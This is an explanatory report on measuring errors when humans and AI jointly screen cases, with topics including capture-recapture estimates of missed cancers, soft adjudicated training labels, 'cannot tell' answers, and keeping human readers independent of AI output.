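Capture–recapture can greatly underestimate how many cancers both readers miss. In the English screening records that Quinn and colleagues analysed, both readers had flagged 3,251 of the women with cancer, and only one reader had flagged another 680. Capture–recapture would estimate that both readers had missed at most 36, however the 680 were divided between them. Follow-up found 2,925 women whose cancer both had missed, though many of these cancers were probably impossible to see at the time.

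Chang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Screening* that when readers tend to find the same cases, the method still gives a minimum for the number of cases missed. In their invented example, three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. The overlap between the AI reviewers' choices implies that they missed at least 150 acceptable papers, so they found at most 44% of the acceptable papers. Checking a random sample of 192 of the 800 rejected papers would estimate the number missed to within about 50, without any assumption about overlap.

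False alarms cause the opposite error by making the estimate too high. If the AI's list also contained 15 false alarms that nobody had removed, the estimate in the first example would rise from 100 to about 118.

The estimate also becomes very uncertain when the overlap is small. In *From Pain Relief to Multidimensional Outcomes*, a review of medical literature, two people checked an AI's screening decisions on 5,719 records. One changed four decisions and the other changed nine. They agreed with each other on 99.8% of the records, but had no changes in common. If all 13 changes were real corrections, a version of the formula designed for small numbers gives an estimate of 49 AI errors in total, plus or minus 59.

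### Keeping doubt in the training labels

Developers can train the model on the probability that each adjudicated label is right, instead of treating every label as certain. With the adjudicator who favours the human, they would find from seeded cases and a sample of agreements that a decision for the human is right about 65% of the time, a decision for the AI 94%, and an agreement 99%. If the AI puts 90% on its own answer and the adjudicator rejects it, a label treated as certain pushes the model toward the other answer with a strength of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for a 65% label.

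Softer labels reduce the damage from random mistakes but don't remove a consistent bias. If the adjudicator always wrongly sides with the human on faint masses, the average figure of 65% is far too high for those cases. The developers need to estimate the rate for faint masses separately, which requires enough seeded cases with faint masses.

Adjudicators also need to be able to answer "neither" or "cannot tell". In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), AI agents recalculated the answers to medical questions. Of the 887 answers on which they largely agreed, 66 were "N/A" instead of a number. The researchers set aside another 160 questions on which the agents couldn't agree, instead of forcing an answer. Dropping such cases permanently would leave a test of mostly easy questions, on which any model would score higher.

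People need a shared definition of "cannot tell", though. Reviewers in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) checked explanations of why AI agents had failed to reproduce published results. They answered "unsure" for 10 of 49 explanations, and most of their disagreements came from using that answer differently. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), which tests whether models can apply written rules, separates two meanings. The rules may leave a case undecided, so that "unknown" is the right answer, or reviewers may have been unable to settle what the right answer was.

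Developers should keep both readers' original answers next to the final label, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* did, along with the reasons for each decision. The original answers let developers apply a different rule later or check whether the readers have begun to make the same mistakes. It also helps to record whether each reader had seen the AI's answer.

Later outcomes can correct the labels. In Norway, 2,779 women were labelled "no cancer" but were later diagnosed with it. A developer who waited for the next screening round could revise those labels, after checking which tumours were visible on the original images. The developer should check outcomes for the cases where the human and the AI agreed as well as those where they disagreed, because revising only the disagreements would repeat discrepant resolution.

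### Protecting the human check

Hospitals can keep human errors more independent of the AI's by having people record their answers before they see the AI's output. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, the specialists who set the reference standard first labelled every image without the AI's output. When they disagreed, they saw each other's answers and looked at the image again, and a senior colleague settled any remaining disagreements.

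The software should lock the first answer, or at least keep a copy when someone changes it. The changes then show how often the AI led someone to correct a mistake and how often it led someone to abandon a correct answer. The drawback is that the AI can't save time on the first reading. Locking the answer also doesn't stop people from gradually picking up the AI's habits.

To measure that, a hospital needs readers who don't see the AI. It can randomly assign a few to work without it for a year or two, and then compare them with their colleagues on an unaided test. A hundred cases that the AI gets wrong would be more than enough to detect a change as large as the one in the earlier example. Detecting a smaller change would take more cases, and several readers in each group, since individuals vary.

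If the AI is helpful, patients shouldn't lose its benefits for the sake of the comparison. The unexposed readers could instead re-read past cases, or act as extra readers whose answers go to an arbitrator. They would also be well suited to checking the random sample of agreements, because they are less likely to repeat errors their colleagues have picked up from the AI.

Some evidence suggests that human readers are worth keeping because they notice relevant studies that language models miss. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine attempts by people and language models to find relevant studies. Seven of the 316 confirmed studies were found in only one attempt, each time by a human. The comparison can't include studies that every attempt missed.

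An unexposed group becomes harder to maintain as AI spreads. New radiologists may have trained with AI, and those who haven't may have learned from colleagues or textbooks that rely on its labels. This makes it more important to test readers before they start using AI, and to keep the test cases and answers for later comparison.
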